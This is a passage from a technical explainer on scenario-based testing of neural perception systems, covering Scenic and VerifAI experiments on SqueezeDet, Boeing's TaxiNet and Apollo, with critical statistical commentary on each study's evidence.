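| 8. Position, with the car staying close at the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
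| 9. Position and model, with the car staying close | 58.6% |

If varying a feature raises precision, its original value contributed to the failure, while if precision stays low, the feature matters less. Moving the whole arrangement elsewhere on the map (variant 2) left precision at about 50%, so the background was not the main problem. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80%, close to the network's usual level. Comparing variants 5 and 6 shows the effect of the viewing angle, and comparing 5 and 8 shows the effect of distance. The researchers concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed, and that the model mattered little when the car was close.

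That last conclusion is weakly supported. It depends on treating the 5.5-point difference between variants 4 and 9 as small, yet the researchers take the 6.5-point difference between variants 5 and 8 as confirmation that distance matters. With 150 images per variant, chance alone could produce a one-point gap between two such differences. No variant changed only the colour, so some of the effect credited to the car model may be due to colour.

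They then used the diagnosis to retrain the network. They replaced a tenth of the training set, 400 of its 1,000 one-car images, and tested each new network on 400 general images.

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Edited copies of the misclassified image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

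Classical augmentation, which made the edited copies by cropping, flipping and blurring an existing image, made the network worse, presumably because the network overfitted to 400 versions of one picture. The program for close cars did better because it kept what seemed to matter about the failure and let everything else vary. The narrowest program, which also fixed the angle, helped less, and the researchers suspect overfitting there too. They report no repeated runs for this table. In the overlap experiment, precision varied by several points between runs, so the 4.5-point gain is promising, but the 1.1-point gain could easily be noise.

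### Why editing a program can isolate a cause

A tester with only a large random collection of images would struggle to reach the same diagnosis. To find out whether the car's colour caused the failure, the tester would need images that match the original in everything except colour. With 13 equally likely models and a random time of day, only about one random image in 312 shares both the model and the hour of the original. That is about three of the 1,000 one-car training images, and those three may still differ from the original in distance, angle, weather or background.

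Features in images collected by driving also occur together, which makes failures hard to explain. A nearby car is often the one ahead in the same lane, so the camera sees it from behind. If the detector fails on such images, an engineer can't tell from them whether the distance or the angle caused the failure. In a scenario program, the engineer can change one line and leave the others alone to test the effect of that change.

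Recent tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, use the same idea. *DO-Bench* (2026) derives ten test questions from each scene, so that differences in the answers come from deliberate changes rather than from a different picture. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses sets of images from the driving simulator CARLA that differ in only one visual concept, because real traffic scenes that match in every other respect are hard to find in large numbers.

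The method can isolate only the features that the program controls. Moving a car to another part of the map changes the background, but it can also change the slope of the road and the direction of the sunlight. Anything set by the game rather than the program can also differ between two images, even when the program specifies the same scene for both.

### Rules that describe failures

The debugging experiment needed a person to guess which features to vary. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, automated the guess. They again used SqueezeDet and GTA V, with a network trained on 10,000 game images, and wrote four Scenic programs for awkward traffic situations. For each program, their method works as follows:

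1. Generate 950 scenes, render them and run the detector on the images.
2. Label each image correct or incorrect. An image counts as correct if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, exceeds 0.8.
3. Set the images aside and keep a table of semantic parameters, such as distance, car model and hour, with the label for each scene.
4. Search the table for rules that predict the label. One technique is a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by a single parameter. Another, called anchors, looks for conditions that are sufficient for a given result in the neighbourhood of one example.
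5. Add the best rule to the program as a requirement, generate 500 new images and measure how often the detector fails.

The first program puts a car on a striped traffic island, 5 to 20 metres from the camera. The detector failed on 34.7% of its scenes. The best rule for failure required the car to be within 8.84 metres, in a certain part of the map, and of the game's Pranger model. When this rule was added to the program, the detector failed on 87.2% of new scenes. A rule for success, which in effect required the car to be more than about 11 metres away, raised the share of correct images from 65.3% to 89.4%. Fremont and colleagues had also found that SqueezeDet did worse on close cars. This is odd behaviour for a detector and suggests a gap in both training sets.

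| Situation | Failures, original program | Failures, with the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| Car partly hidden at a T-junction | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging against a low sun | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Car cutting in, with another over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% |

Scenes that fit these rules often make the detector fail, but most failures fall outside the rules. Kim and colleagues report that their failure rules had very low recall, in some cases zero. The rule for the last situation covers few failures because it fixes the models of three cars and limits several of their colour values. If the program picks each model independently and uniformly from the 14 in its list, only one scene in 2,744 has the required models. Even with a failure rate of 57.3%, such scenes would make up about one in 500 of the detector's failures, and fewer once the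 colour limits apply. Retraining on that rule alone would therefore leave almost all of the failures unaddressed.

The 500 new images confirm that the rule's conditions together predict failure, but this is only a correlation and does not show which conditions are necessary. Varying one condition at a time, as in the debugging experiment, would identify the necessary ones.

The definition of failure also matters. With an F1 threshold of 0.8, a detector that misses one car fails on an image of two cars but can still pass on an image of four.

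GTA V placed pedestrians near the camera in scenes whose program contained none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues could neither remove the pedestrians nor record where they stood. They suspect that this is why anchors did no better than decision trees at the T-junction. In the notation R(s, h), the pedestrians belong to h, so no rule over the parameters in s could include them. The researchers planned to move to a simulator that gave them more control, such as CARLA.

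### What the game images leave open

Both studies trained and tested the detector only on images from GTA V. The 72.8% precision on rainy nights therefore applies to the game's rain and doesn't estimate how the detector would perform with a real car's camera in the rain. The retraining results have the same limitation, because a network trained on more close cars may have learned something general about close cars or something about how this game draws them.

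Fremont and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained only on GTA V images detected cars well in real photographs. This makes some transfer plausible but doesn't show that the gains from the overlap and close-car programs carry over to real photographs. The obvious check would have been to compare the original and retrained networks on real photographs of overlapping or nearby cars, but neither study reports one. Measuring how rendered images differ from camera images became a separate line of research.

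### Newer models

The best documented recent use of Scenic in perception testing is in *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a language for specifying tests of language models. In the driving tests, a Lumos program chooses the content of a scene, such as whether a barrier stands ahead. Scenic turns these choices into a concrete scene, CARLA renders it, and a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about the image. The researchers tested two small open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on 200 images for each combination of question and weather type. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

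| Question | Model | Clear noon | Hard rain at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

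Qwen2-VL's collapse on right turns in the rain may reflect caution rather than poor perception, although Chaudhary and colleagues call it a critical safety risk. The correct answer to the right-turn question is always yes, so a model that answers more cautiously in rain will score badly even if it detects the road correctly. In the one such failure that the researchers print, Qwen2-VL's answer advises against the turn because "the visibility is poor". The rest of the table also fits this reading, since the model's score on the question about stopping went up in the rain and its score on the building hardly changed. Rain changed the model's answers, but the test can't separate poor perception from caution. Adding scenes in which something blocks the turn would help, because a model that always advised against turning would then be right on some scenes and wrong on others.

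LLaVA's result on stopping is more worrying. Its answers were usually wrong in clear weather, and one answer to the driver described the road as clear when a barrier was directly ahead.

Engineers also use scenes written as code to train detectors. In *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026), researchers gave Claude Fable 5 a reference photograph and had it write Python code that builds the terrain in the 3D program Blender. They used such scenes to make training images for YOLOv11-L, a much newer detector than SqueezeDet. Anyone who wants to know what the detector learned from can at least read the code, but the code describes individual scenes and need not define a probability distribution.

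Larger commercial models fail on rendered scenes too. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) tested models on images of a car's interior, using a fixed list of semantic parameters instead of a scenario language. On randomly chosen scenes, GPT-5-Chat got at least one of 12 features wrong in 71.7% of cases and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 38.2%. GPT-5-Chat's most common mistake was describing a happy driver as serious.

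Unlike the GTA V studies, this one checked whether results on simulated images matched results on real ones. The researchers recreated 53 scenes in a real car, with a doll for the baby, and ran a BMW prototype on both versions. For 89% of the features, the prototype was either right on both images or wrong on both. This is encouraging for that prototype and that camera, but Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* that matching answers do not prove that a system relied on the same parts of both images.

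## Searching for failures in an aircraft taxiing system with VerifAI

The tests on GTA V images evaluated a detector one picture at a time, which is not enough for an aircraft that steers by its camera. One poor estimate may do no harm if the next ones are good, while a small error that persists for ten seconds can take the aircraft off the runway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) therefore tested whole runs of TaxiNet, a Boeing prototype of such a system, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They used VerifAI, the toolkit used to find the crash at the traffic cones.

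### How VerifAI searches

An engineer gives VerifAI a system that can run in a simulator, a requirement, and a feature space, which is VerifAI's name for the semantic input space. The feature space can be a list of ranges in Python or a Scenic program. VerifAI then repeats five steps:

1. A sampler picks a scene from the feature space.
2. VerifAI sends the scene to the simulator over a network connection.
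3. The simulator runs the system from that scene and returns the trajectory, a record of positions and other quantities over time.
4. A monitor calculates a score from the trajectory. The lower the score, the worse the run.
5. If the score is below a threshold, VerifAI adds the scene to an error table, which has a row for each counterexample and a column for each semantic parameter.

In the traffic cone test, the car followed its lane using conventional image processing, while a neural network estimated the distance to the cones. When this distance fell below 15 metres, the car began to change lanes. Dreossi and colleagues required it to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot during the lane change. The sampler varied the positions and headings of all objects, the colour of the disabled car, and the speed and reaction time of the tested car. In the crash with the orange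 car, the lane change began too late because the network had missed the cones.

The ranges determine what such a search can find. *Basic Usage*, part of VerifAI's documentation, gives a feature space for a scene of this kind. It describes the broken-down car's colour by three numbers, with ranges of 0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.75 and 0 to 0.5. If these are the amounts of red, green and blue, the feature space contains orange and brown but no white, black or blue. A search in it can find that an orange car hides the cones, but not whether a white one would too.

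The error table can also mislead if it holds only failures, as it does with the settings in that documentation. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 500 images on which a car detector failed. Thirteen of them showed a white car from behind on a forest road, with other cars facing the camera, and the paper concludes that the detector does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. But those 13 images are 2.6% of the failures, and the combination may have been just as common among the images that the detector got right. An engineer can check this only by recording the successful runs as well.

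### Robustness values

VerifAI usually scores a run by its robustness value, ρ, which measures by how much the run satisfies a requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the plane within 1.5 metres of the runway's centreline. If c(t) is the plane's distance from the centreline in metres at time t, the margin at that time is 1.5 − c(t).

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a set of driving tests written in Scenic, give the standard rules for combining margins. If a condition must hold at every moment, ρ is the lowest margin in the run. If it must hold at some moment, ρ is the highest. For Boeing's requirement,

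ρ = min over t of (1.5 − c(t)).

Here is an invented run of five seconds:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centreline (m) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Margin (m) | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The lowest margin is −0.3, so the run violates the requirement by 30 centimetres. If the plane had turned back at 1.3 metres, ρ would have been 0.2. If it had strayed by at most 0.4 metres, ρ would have been 1.1. Both runs would pass, but a search algorithm can use the difference in ρ to determine which one came closer to failing.

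The robustness value depends only on the worst moment of a run, so a plane that is 30 centimetres over the limit for one second gets the same −0.3 as one that is 30 centimetres over throughout. When Chang and colleagues scored the gaps between vehicles, they also tried adding up the violations over a run, and they note that this can change which of two runs counts as worse.

In many of the TaxiNet tests, the plane started up to 8 metres from the centreline, so it violated Boeing's requirement from the outset. For these tests Fremont and colleagues used a weaker requirement: at some point in the first 10 seconds, the plane must come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then stay there until the end of the 30-second run. By the rules above,

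ρ = max over u from 0 to 10 of [min over t ≥ u of (1.5 − c(t))].

A later u leaves fewer moments to take the minimum over, so the minimum cannot fall and the maximum always occurs at u = 10. The formula therefore reduces to the lowest margin between second 10 and second 30, and it does not restrict what the plane does before then. A plane that started 8 metres from the centreline, drifted to 15 metres, and was back within the limit from second 10 onwards would pass. Fremont and colleagues also counted how often the plane left the runway, which captures the most dangerous deviations that the formula misses.

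### Passive and active samplers

A passive sampler ignores the scores, and the simplest one draws scenes at random. Random draws leave gaps and clusters. A Halton sequence avoids these by placing each new point in a gap left by earlier points. For a time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the sequence can start with noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7:30 am, 1:30 pm, 10:30 am and 4:30 pm. Other parameters follow similar sequences with different step patterns, so the points also spread evenly over combinations of values.

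An active sampler uses the scores of earlier runs to search for runs with worse scores. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler divides the range of each parameter into equal intervals, called buckets, and gives each bucket a probability. When a run violates the requirement, the sampler raises the probability of the buckets that the run's parameter values came from. In a simple version of this update, each violation multiplies all the bucket probabilities for a parameter by 0.9, then adds 0.1 to the probability of the bucket used in that run. With five buckets, each starts at 20%. After ten violations from the same bucket, that bucket has a probability of 72% and the others have 7% each.

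Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical model to predict the scores of scenes the simulator has not yet run, and uses the predictions to choose the next scene. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists a third active sampler, simulated annealing, which Dreossi and colleagues had classified as passive.

Cross-entropy sampling tends to find many similar failures, because it keeps returning to the first bad region it finds. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a sampler that also rewards exploration. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best while still playing. After t runs, a bucket with n visits gets the value

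(share of its visits that were counterexamples) + √(2 ln t / n),

and the sampler picks the bucket with the highest value. Suppose that after 100 runs, one bucket has produced 20 counterexamples in 50 visits and another has produced none in 5. The first gets 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83, and the second gets 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the sampler tries the second. In seven driving scenarios in CARLA, this sampler found more counterexamples than Halton and slightly fewer than cross-entropy, and its counterexamples were more varied than those from cross-entropy.

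The choice of sampler matters because simulation is slow. For example, 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each add up to 33 hours of simulated time. Viswanadha and colleagues also ran five simulators in parallel and completed roughly three to five times as many runs in half an hour.

### Retraining on counterexamples

An engineer can add the counterexamples to the training data and retrain the network. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues call this counterexample-guided data augmentation. They tested it on SqueezeDet, the detector from the GTA V experiments, using a simple image generator that pasted pictures of cars onto photographs of roads. The generator had 14 parameters, including the background, the positions of up to three cars, and the brightness.

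The detector initially had 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall on ordinary images from the generator. The researchers collected images on which precision or recall fell below 75%, added 750 of them to the 1,500 training images, and kept others for testing. The table shows results, averaged over five experiments, on a test set of counterexamples from several samplers.

| Images added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
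|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Edited copies of training images | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples from Halton sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |

Counterexamples helped more than edited copies. Cross-entropy sampling produced the smallest gain in recall, probably because its counterexamples resembled one another. Halton sampling did best overall but took 92 seconds to find each counterexample, compared with 30 seconds for random sampling.

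The experiment did not include the obvious control of adding 750 new images without checking whether the detector fails on them. Some of the gain may therefore come from more varied data, whether or not the images are counterexamples. The TaxiNet study later included this control, with a different result.

The researchers also repeated the cycle of search and retraining. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They suggest that the growing difficulty of finding failures is an informal measure of assurance. It is reasonable evidence that failures became rarer among the generator's own images, which used 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, but little evidence about roads or cars outside that collection.

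### The taxiing system and its test program

TaxiNet takes images from a camera on the plane's right wing. A neural network estimates two numbers from each image: the plane's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. TaxiNet has since become a common test case. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses a version that sorts its estimates into a few classes, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) verifies a smaller taxiing network using a trained generator in place of the renderer.

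Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it had used for training, so they did not know where the gaps in the training data were. After a first round of experiments, Boeing disclosed the training settings. The researchers then trained their own copy of the network and repeated the tests. The published figures come from this second round.

The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the images and simulated the plane's motion. The Scenic program varied six semantic parameters:

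| Parameter | Values in the program |
|---|---|
| Time of day | uniform between 6 am and 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two thirds of scenes, otherwise uniform between 25% and 100% |
| Distance along the runway | uniform between 0 and 2,000 m |
| Distance from the centreline | uniform, up to 8 m to the left or right |
| Heading | uniform, up to 30° from the centreline |

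In rainy scenes, the program allowed only cloud types that can occur with rain. The researchers chose the starting positions and headings so that a plane with good steering could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds. They also varied a tyre mark on the runway at first, but removed it because it made almost no difference.

The lower limit for rain is 25% because Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below about that value. If they had started the range at 0%, a quarter of the rainy scenes, or one in twelve of all scenes, would have been rainy in the program but dry in the image, making any comparison between wet and dry scenes unreliable.

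With the limit at 25%, the labels match the images, but the program never samples light rain, so neither the universal claim nor the probabilistic claim about TaxiNet covers it. A reader of the program can see this gap but not the reason for it, which the researchers give in a footnote to their paper. A comment next to the number would help, especially if someone later runs the program in a simulator that does draw light rain. The percentage is an X-Plane setting, so a reader has to look at the images to know how heavy 25% rain is.

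### What made the plane miss the centreline

Fremont and colleagues ran more than 4,000 randomly chosen scenes. TaxiNet met the weaker requirement in 55.2% of them, and the plane left the runway entirely in 9.1%. Failures were therefore easy to find, and explaining them was the harder task.

The researchers began by plotting the robustness value of every run against each parameter. Three patterns stood out:

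- **Early morning.** The plane consistently failed to follow the centreline early in the morning but did well later in the morning. The researchers attribute this to dim light.
- **A runway intersection.** When the plane started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, it veered far off, with ρ around −30. The airport map shows another runway crossing there at about 1,450 metres, and the rendered images show that the crossing hides the centreline and edge markings.
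- **Clouds.** At 8 am, the plane did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky. At 2 pm, it did worse under the clear sky.

The afternoon result was puzzling because a runway in clear afternoon light is easy to see. Too much brightness could not explain it, since TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under clouds.

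To test this explanation, they wrote a new Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, so that only the time of day varied. They ran it twice with Halton sampling, once normally and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. Performance fluctuated strongly during the afternoon in the normal run, but the fluctuations disappeared without shadows.

This is better evidence than the researchers have for the other two causes, because here they removed the suspected cause and changed nothing else in the scene. They did not brighten the early morning scenes or restore the hidden markings at the intersection. The intersection explanation is still convincing, because the failures occur exactly where the map shows the crossing. Dim light is a plausible cause of the early morning failures, but other features of those images, such as their colours, could contribute.

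The shadow was not one of the six semantic parameters. In the notation R(s, h), the time and clouds in s determine the shadow's position and sharpness, but a setting in h determines whether X-Plane draws shadows at all. The researchers could test their explanation only because X-Plane let them change that setting. In a simulator without shadows, the same program would have described the same scenes, and the tests would have missed this failure.

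The cloud pattern also shows a limitation of the cross-entropy sampler, which keeps separate probabilities for each parameter. It can learn that failures are common at 8 am and 2 pm, and under stratus clouds and clear skies, but not that stratus clouds are a problem at 8 am and clear skies at 2 pm. A plot of performance against time for each cloud type shows these combinations immediately.

Finally, the researchers checked which part of the system caused the failures. They replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading from the simulator and repeated the failed runs. The plane met the requirement every time, so the controller works when its inputs are correct and the failures came from the network's errors. The test does not show how large an error the controller can tolerate.

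This check matters because a system can fail without any perception errors, and retraining a detector would not prevent such failures. In a separate study, Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI to test a CARLA driving agent that had no perception component. The agent had to turn right while another car ran a red light, and it failed by coming within 5 metres of that car in about 21% of 2,000 runs on one map and 17% on another.

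### Retraining TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks on images from their own Scenic programs, using one image per scene and as many images as the original. For the first network, they drew scenes at random from the test program. For the second, they used Halton sampling. For the third, they changed the program so that half the scenes lay between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway, around the intersection, and 35% lay in the first 400 metres, where the second network had also done poorly.

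| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New scenes, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| New scenes, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes at the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the varied scenes in the test program. The new network's performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds, although nobody had chosen its training data to emphasize shadows or dim light.

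If each test used about 4,000 runs, the differences between 82% and 83% and between 0.6% and 0.5% (about four runs) could be due to chance. The fall in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is far too large to be due to chance in the test runs. The more even coverage of Halton sampling may explain it, but the researchers report only one network of each kind, and a second training run on the same data might have given a different result.

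The third network rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than the other two. This is to be expected, because the stretch from 400 to 1,200 metres made up 40% of the scenes in the original program and only 10% in the new one. The overall figure of 86% depends on starting positions being spread evenly along the runway. If most planes started in the middle stretch, one of the other networks could be a better choice.

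The researchers also tried adding images to the existing training set instead of replacing it. They took the network with 82%, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20%, and trained it further.

| Added images | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
| More scenes from the test program | 85% |
| Failures found by cross-entropy sampling | 82% |
| Scenes at the runway intersection | 73% |

Ordinary images helped most, images of failures did not help at all, and images of the intersection made the network considerably worse. The paper doesn't explain the drop to 73%. Perhaps the markings are hidden at the intersection, so the network learned to rely on other image features that are less reliable elsewhere.

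These results don't contradict the success of counterexamples in the 2018 car detector experiment, because the 2018 table shows accuracy on counterexamples, while the TaxiNet figures show performance over the whole test program. The TaxiNet results do suggest that engineers should always compare counterexamples with an equal number of ordinary images and test on the full range of scenes.

Even the best network failed in 14% of runs. Fremont and colleagues say that this is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

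### External parameters

Before the TaxiNet study, a Scenic program always defined a fixed distribution. An active sampler needs to change the distribution as it learns, so Fremont and colleagues added external parameters to Scenic, whose values come from a separate sampler. The following two lines, in the syntax of Scenic's current documentation, place an object somewhere along a runway:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
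ego = new Object at (0, VerifaiRange(0, 2000))
```

`VerifaiRange` replaces `Range` so that VerifAI chooses the value. Without the first line, VerifAI uses Halton sampling, which covers the range evenly. With `'ce'`, it uses cross-entropy sampling, which starts with an even distribution and shifts towards values that lead to low scores. The programmer can also supply a different starting distribution, for instance one that favours values they suspect cause failures.

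VerifAI chooses the external parameters first, and Scenic then samples all other random values as usual. A program can therefore sample the colours of two cars from a realistic distribution and use Bayesian optimisation to choose the distance between the cars. If a scene breaks a `require` statement, Scenic rejects it and by default reports a positive score, so the cross-entropy sampler does not count it as a failure.

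The researchers let the cross-entropy sampler search for failures of the network with 82%. After about 1,200 runs, the distribution of starting positions had changed as follows:

| Distance along the runway | Test program | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 m | 10% | 5% |
| 1,200–1,400 m | 10% | 16% |
| 1,400–1,600 m | 10% | 79% |
| All other distances | 70% | about 1% |

The sampler had found the intersection without a map. But the values in the right-hand column are not in the program. They depend on the scores, and therefore on the network, the renderer and the random choices made during sampling. `VerifaiRange(0, 2000)` specifies which positions are possible, but not how often the test used each of them.

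This does not affect tests of the universal claim, which a single counterexample refutes however the sampler found it, but it can distort tests of the probabilistic claim. Suppose a network fails on 90% of starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres and on 15% of all others. It would fail in 22.5% of runs under the test program, but in 74% under the distribution after the search. The same caution applies to the results of Chang and colleagues, who tested two driving agents with the bandit sampler and found that they broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent and the set of scenarios. These figures describe the runs that the sampler chose and may overstate how often the agents fail on scenes drawn evenly from the programs.

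Viswanadha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure rate only from their Halton runs, because the calculation assumes uniform random sampling, which Halton sampling approximates. Other bounds computed from test counts also depend on how the test scenes were chosen.

In principle, an engineer can correct for an active sampler through importance sampling, which weights each run by the probability of its scene under the program divided by its probability under the sampler. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, added such a correction to VerifAI for a related problem. They simulate parts of a route separately, such as a straight road and an intersection, and estimate how often a car would meet a requirement on the whole route. A car that has driven down the straight road enters the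 intersection differently from one that starts there, so they give more weight to runs with realistic starting states. For one requirement, their estimates for seven routes were within 5.4 percentage points of direct simulation. The largest error they highlight, for another requirement, was 11.6 points, because the two sets of starting states overlapped too little.

Too little overlap would also be a problem for TaxiNet. If all 1,200 runs had come from the final distribution, only about 12 would have started in the 70% of the runway that the sampler had almost stopped sampling. Each would need about 500 times the weight of a run from the intersection, so a single failure among them could shift the estimate by several percentage points. It is simpler to use an active sampler to find failures and then run a separate random test to measure how common they are.

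## Repeating simulated failures on a test track

The TaxiNet tests took place entirely in a simulator. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used Scenic and VerifAI to find dangerous situations for a simulated self-driving car. They then recreated some of those situations for the real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California.

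### A hesitating pedestrian

The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's neural networks detect obstacles in data from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross the road, hesitates and then walks on.

The Scenic program fixes the starting positions, the pedestrian's straight path and a walking speed of 1 metre per second. It leaves three semantic parameters to chance, each with a uniform distribution:

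| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Delay before the pedestrian starts to walk | 7–15 s |
| Distance walked before hesitating | 4–7 m |
| Length of the hesitation | 1–3 s |

The researchers built a digital twin of the site, a detailed 3D model, for the LGSVL simulator. They drove around the site collecting LiDAR data and tens of thousands of photographs, turned the LiDAR data into a surface that includes the bumps and cracks in the road, and covered it with textures made from the photographs. Many details that a scenario program leaves to the renderer therefore came from measurements of the actual track.

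The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre, so the robustness value is the smallest distance between them in a run, minus 2.5. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper but only 0.95 metres from its side. A distance of 2.4 metres is therefore a near miss if the pedestrian is in front of the car, but leaves a fair amount of room if the pedestrian is beside it.

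VerifAI generated 1,294 tests, and 2% of them violated the requirement. The researchers plotted the robustness values against the parameters and picked seven tests to repeat on the track. Two were failures (F1 and F2), three were safe but close to failures in the plot (M1 to M3), and two were safe and surrounded by other safe tests (S1 and S2). They left out a second group of failures, which had long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

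### Results on the track

A dummy on a motor-driven platform played the pedestrian. The researchers had wanted it to start moving when the car came within a certain distance, but the platform did not support this. They rewrote the scenario to use a time delay, which was not meant to model pedestrian behavior, and a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. About eight people needed half a day to set everything up and another half a day for around 25 runs, or roughly two and a half person-hours per run.

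| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance on the track, range over runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

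Five of the eight runs of predicted failures were unsafe, compared with one of the 15 runs of tests that had been safe in simulation. One of the five was a collision. In the first run of F1, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy hesitated, and hit it.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference this large if the simulator's predictions were worthless and the six unsafe runs fell at random among the 23. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the probability that at least five of them would be runs of F1 or F2 is

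[C(8, 5) × C(15, 1) + C(8, 6)] / C(23, 6) = 868 / 100,947 ≈ 0.009.

The exact safety limit matters little. If it had been 3 metres, one run of S1 would also have counted as unsafe, and the probability would have been 0.026.

However, this calculation treats the 23 runs as independent, when they are repeats of only seven tests. Runs of the same test share the same planned timing, so they probably succeed or fail together more often than runs of different tests. Comparing whole tests is safer. F1 and F2 had the two highest shares of unsafe runs, which would happen by chance one time in 21 (a probability of about 0.048). This is the strongest evidence such a comparison can give with two predicted failures among seven tests. The simulator very likely helped to find dangerous tests, but 5 in 8 is a rough estimate of how often its failures recur.

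M3 shows why an engineer should also look at the safe runs. Its smallest distance in simulation was larger than S1's, so its robustness value alone did not indicate a risk. The researchers chose M3 because similar parameter values led to failures, and a dummy started by hand could easily miss the planned timing.

The results provide much less information about the tests that passed in simulation. S1 and S2 had no unsafe runs, but five safe runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Such tests make up 98% of the program's scenes, so even a low failure rate among them matters. If 1% of them failed on the track, along with 5 in 8 of the simulated failures, more than 40% of all track failures would come from scenes that had passed in simulation.

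### Causes of the six unsafe runs

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded track data in a tool that displays what Apollo detects, predicts and plans. They propose these causes:

- **Planning (four runs).** Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and going first.
- **Prediction (one run).** Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, which made moving forward appear safe.
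- **Perception (one run).** Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. This was the run that ended in the collision.

The study is therefore better evidence about Apollo as a whole than about its perception component. It also doesn't show that the simulated and real failures had the same causes, because the researchers diagnosed only the track runs. The two unsafe runs of F1 had different causes, one in perception and one in planning, so Apollo can fail in more than one way in the same scene.

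### How far the real and simulated runs diverged

Part of the difference between a simulated test and its track run came from the dummy's timing. To remove this part, the researchers measured the dummy's actual timing in the four track runs with accurate position data, then simulated each run again five times with that timing.

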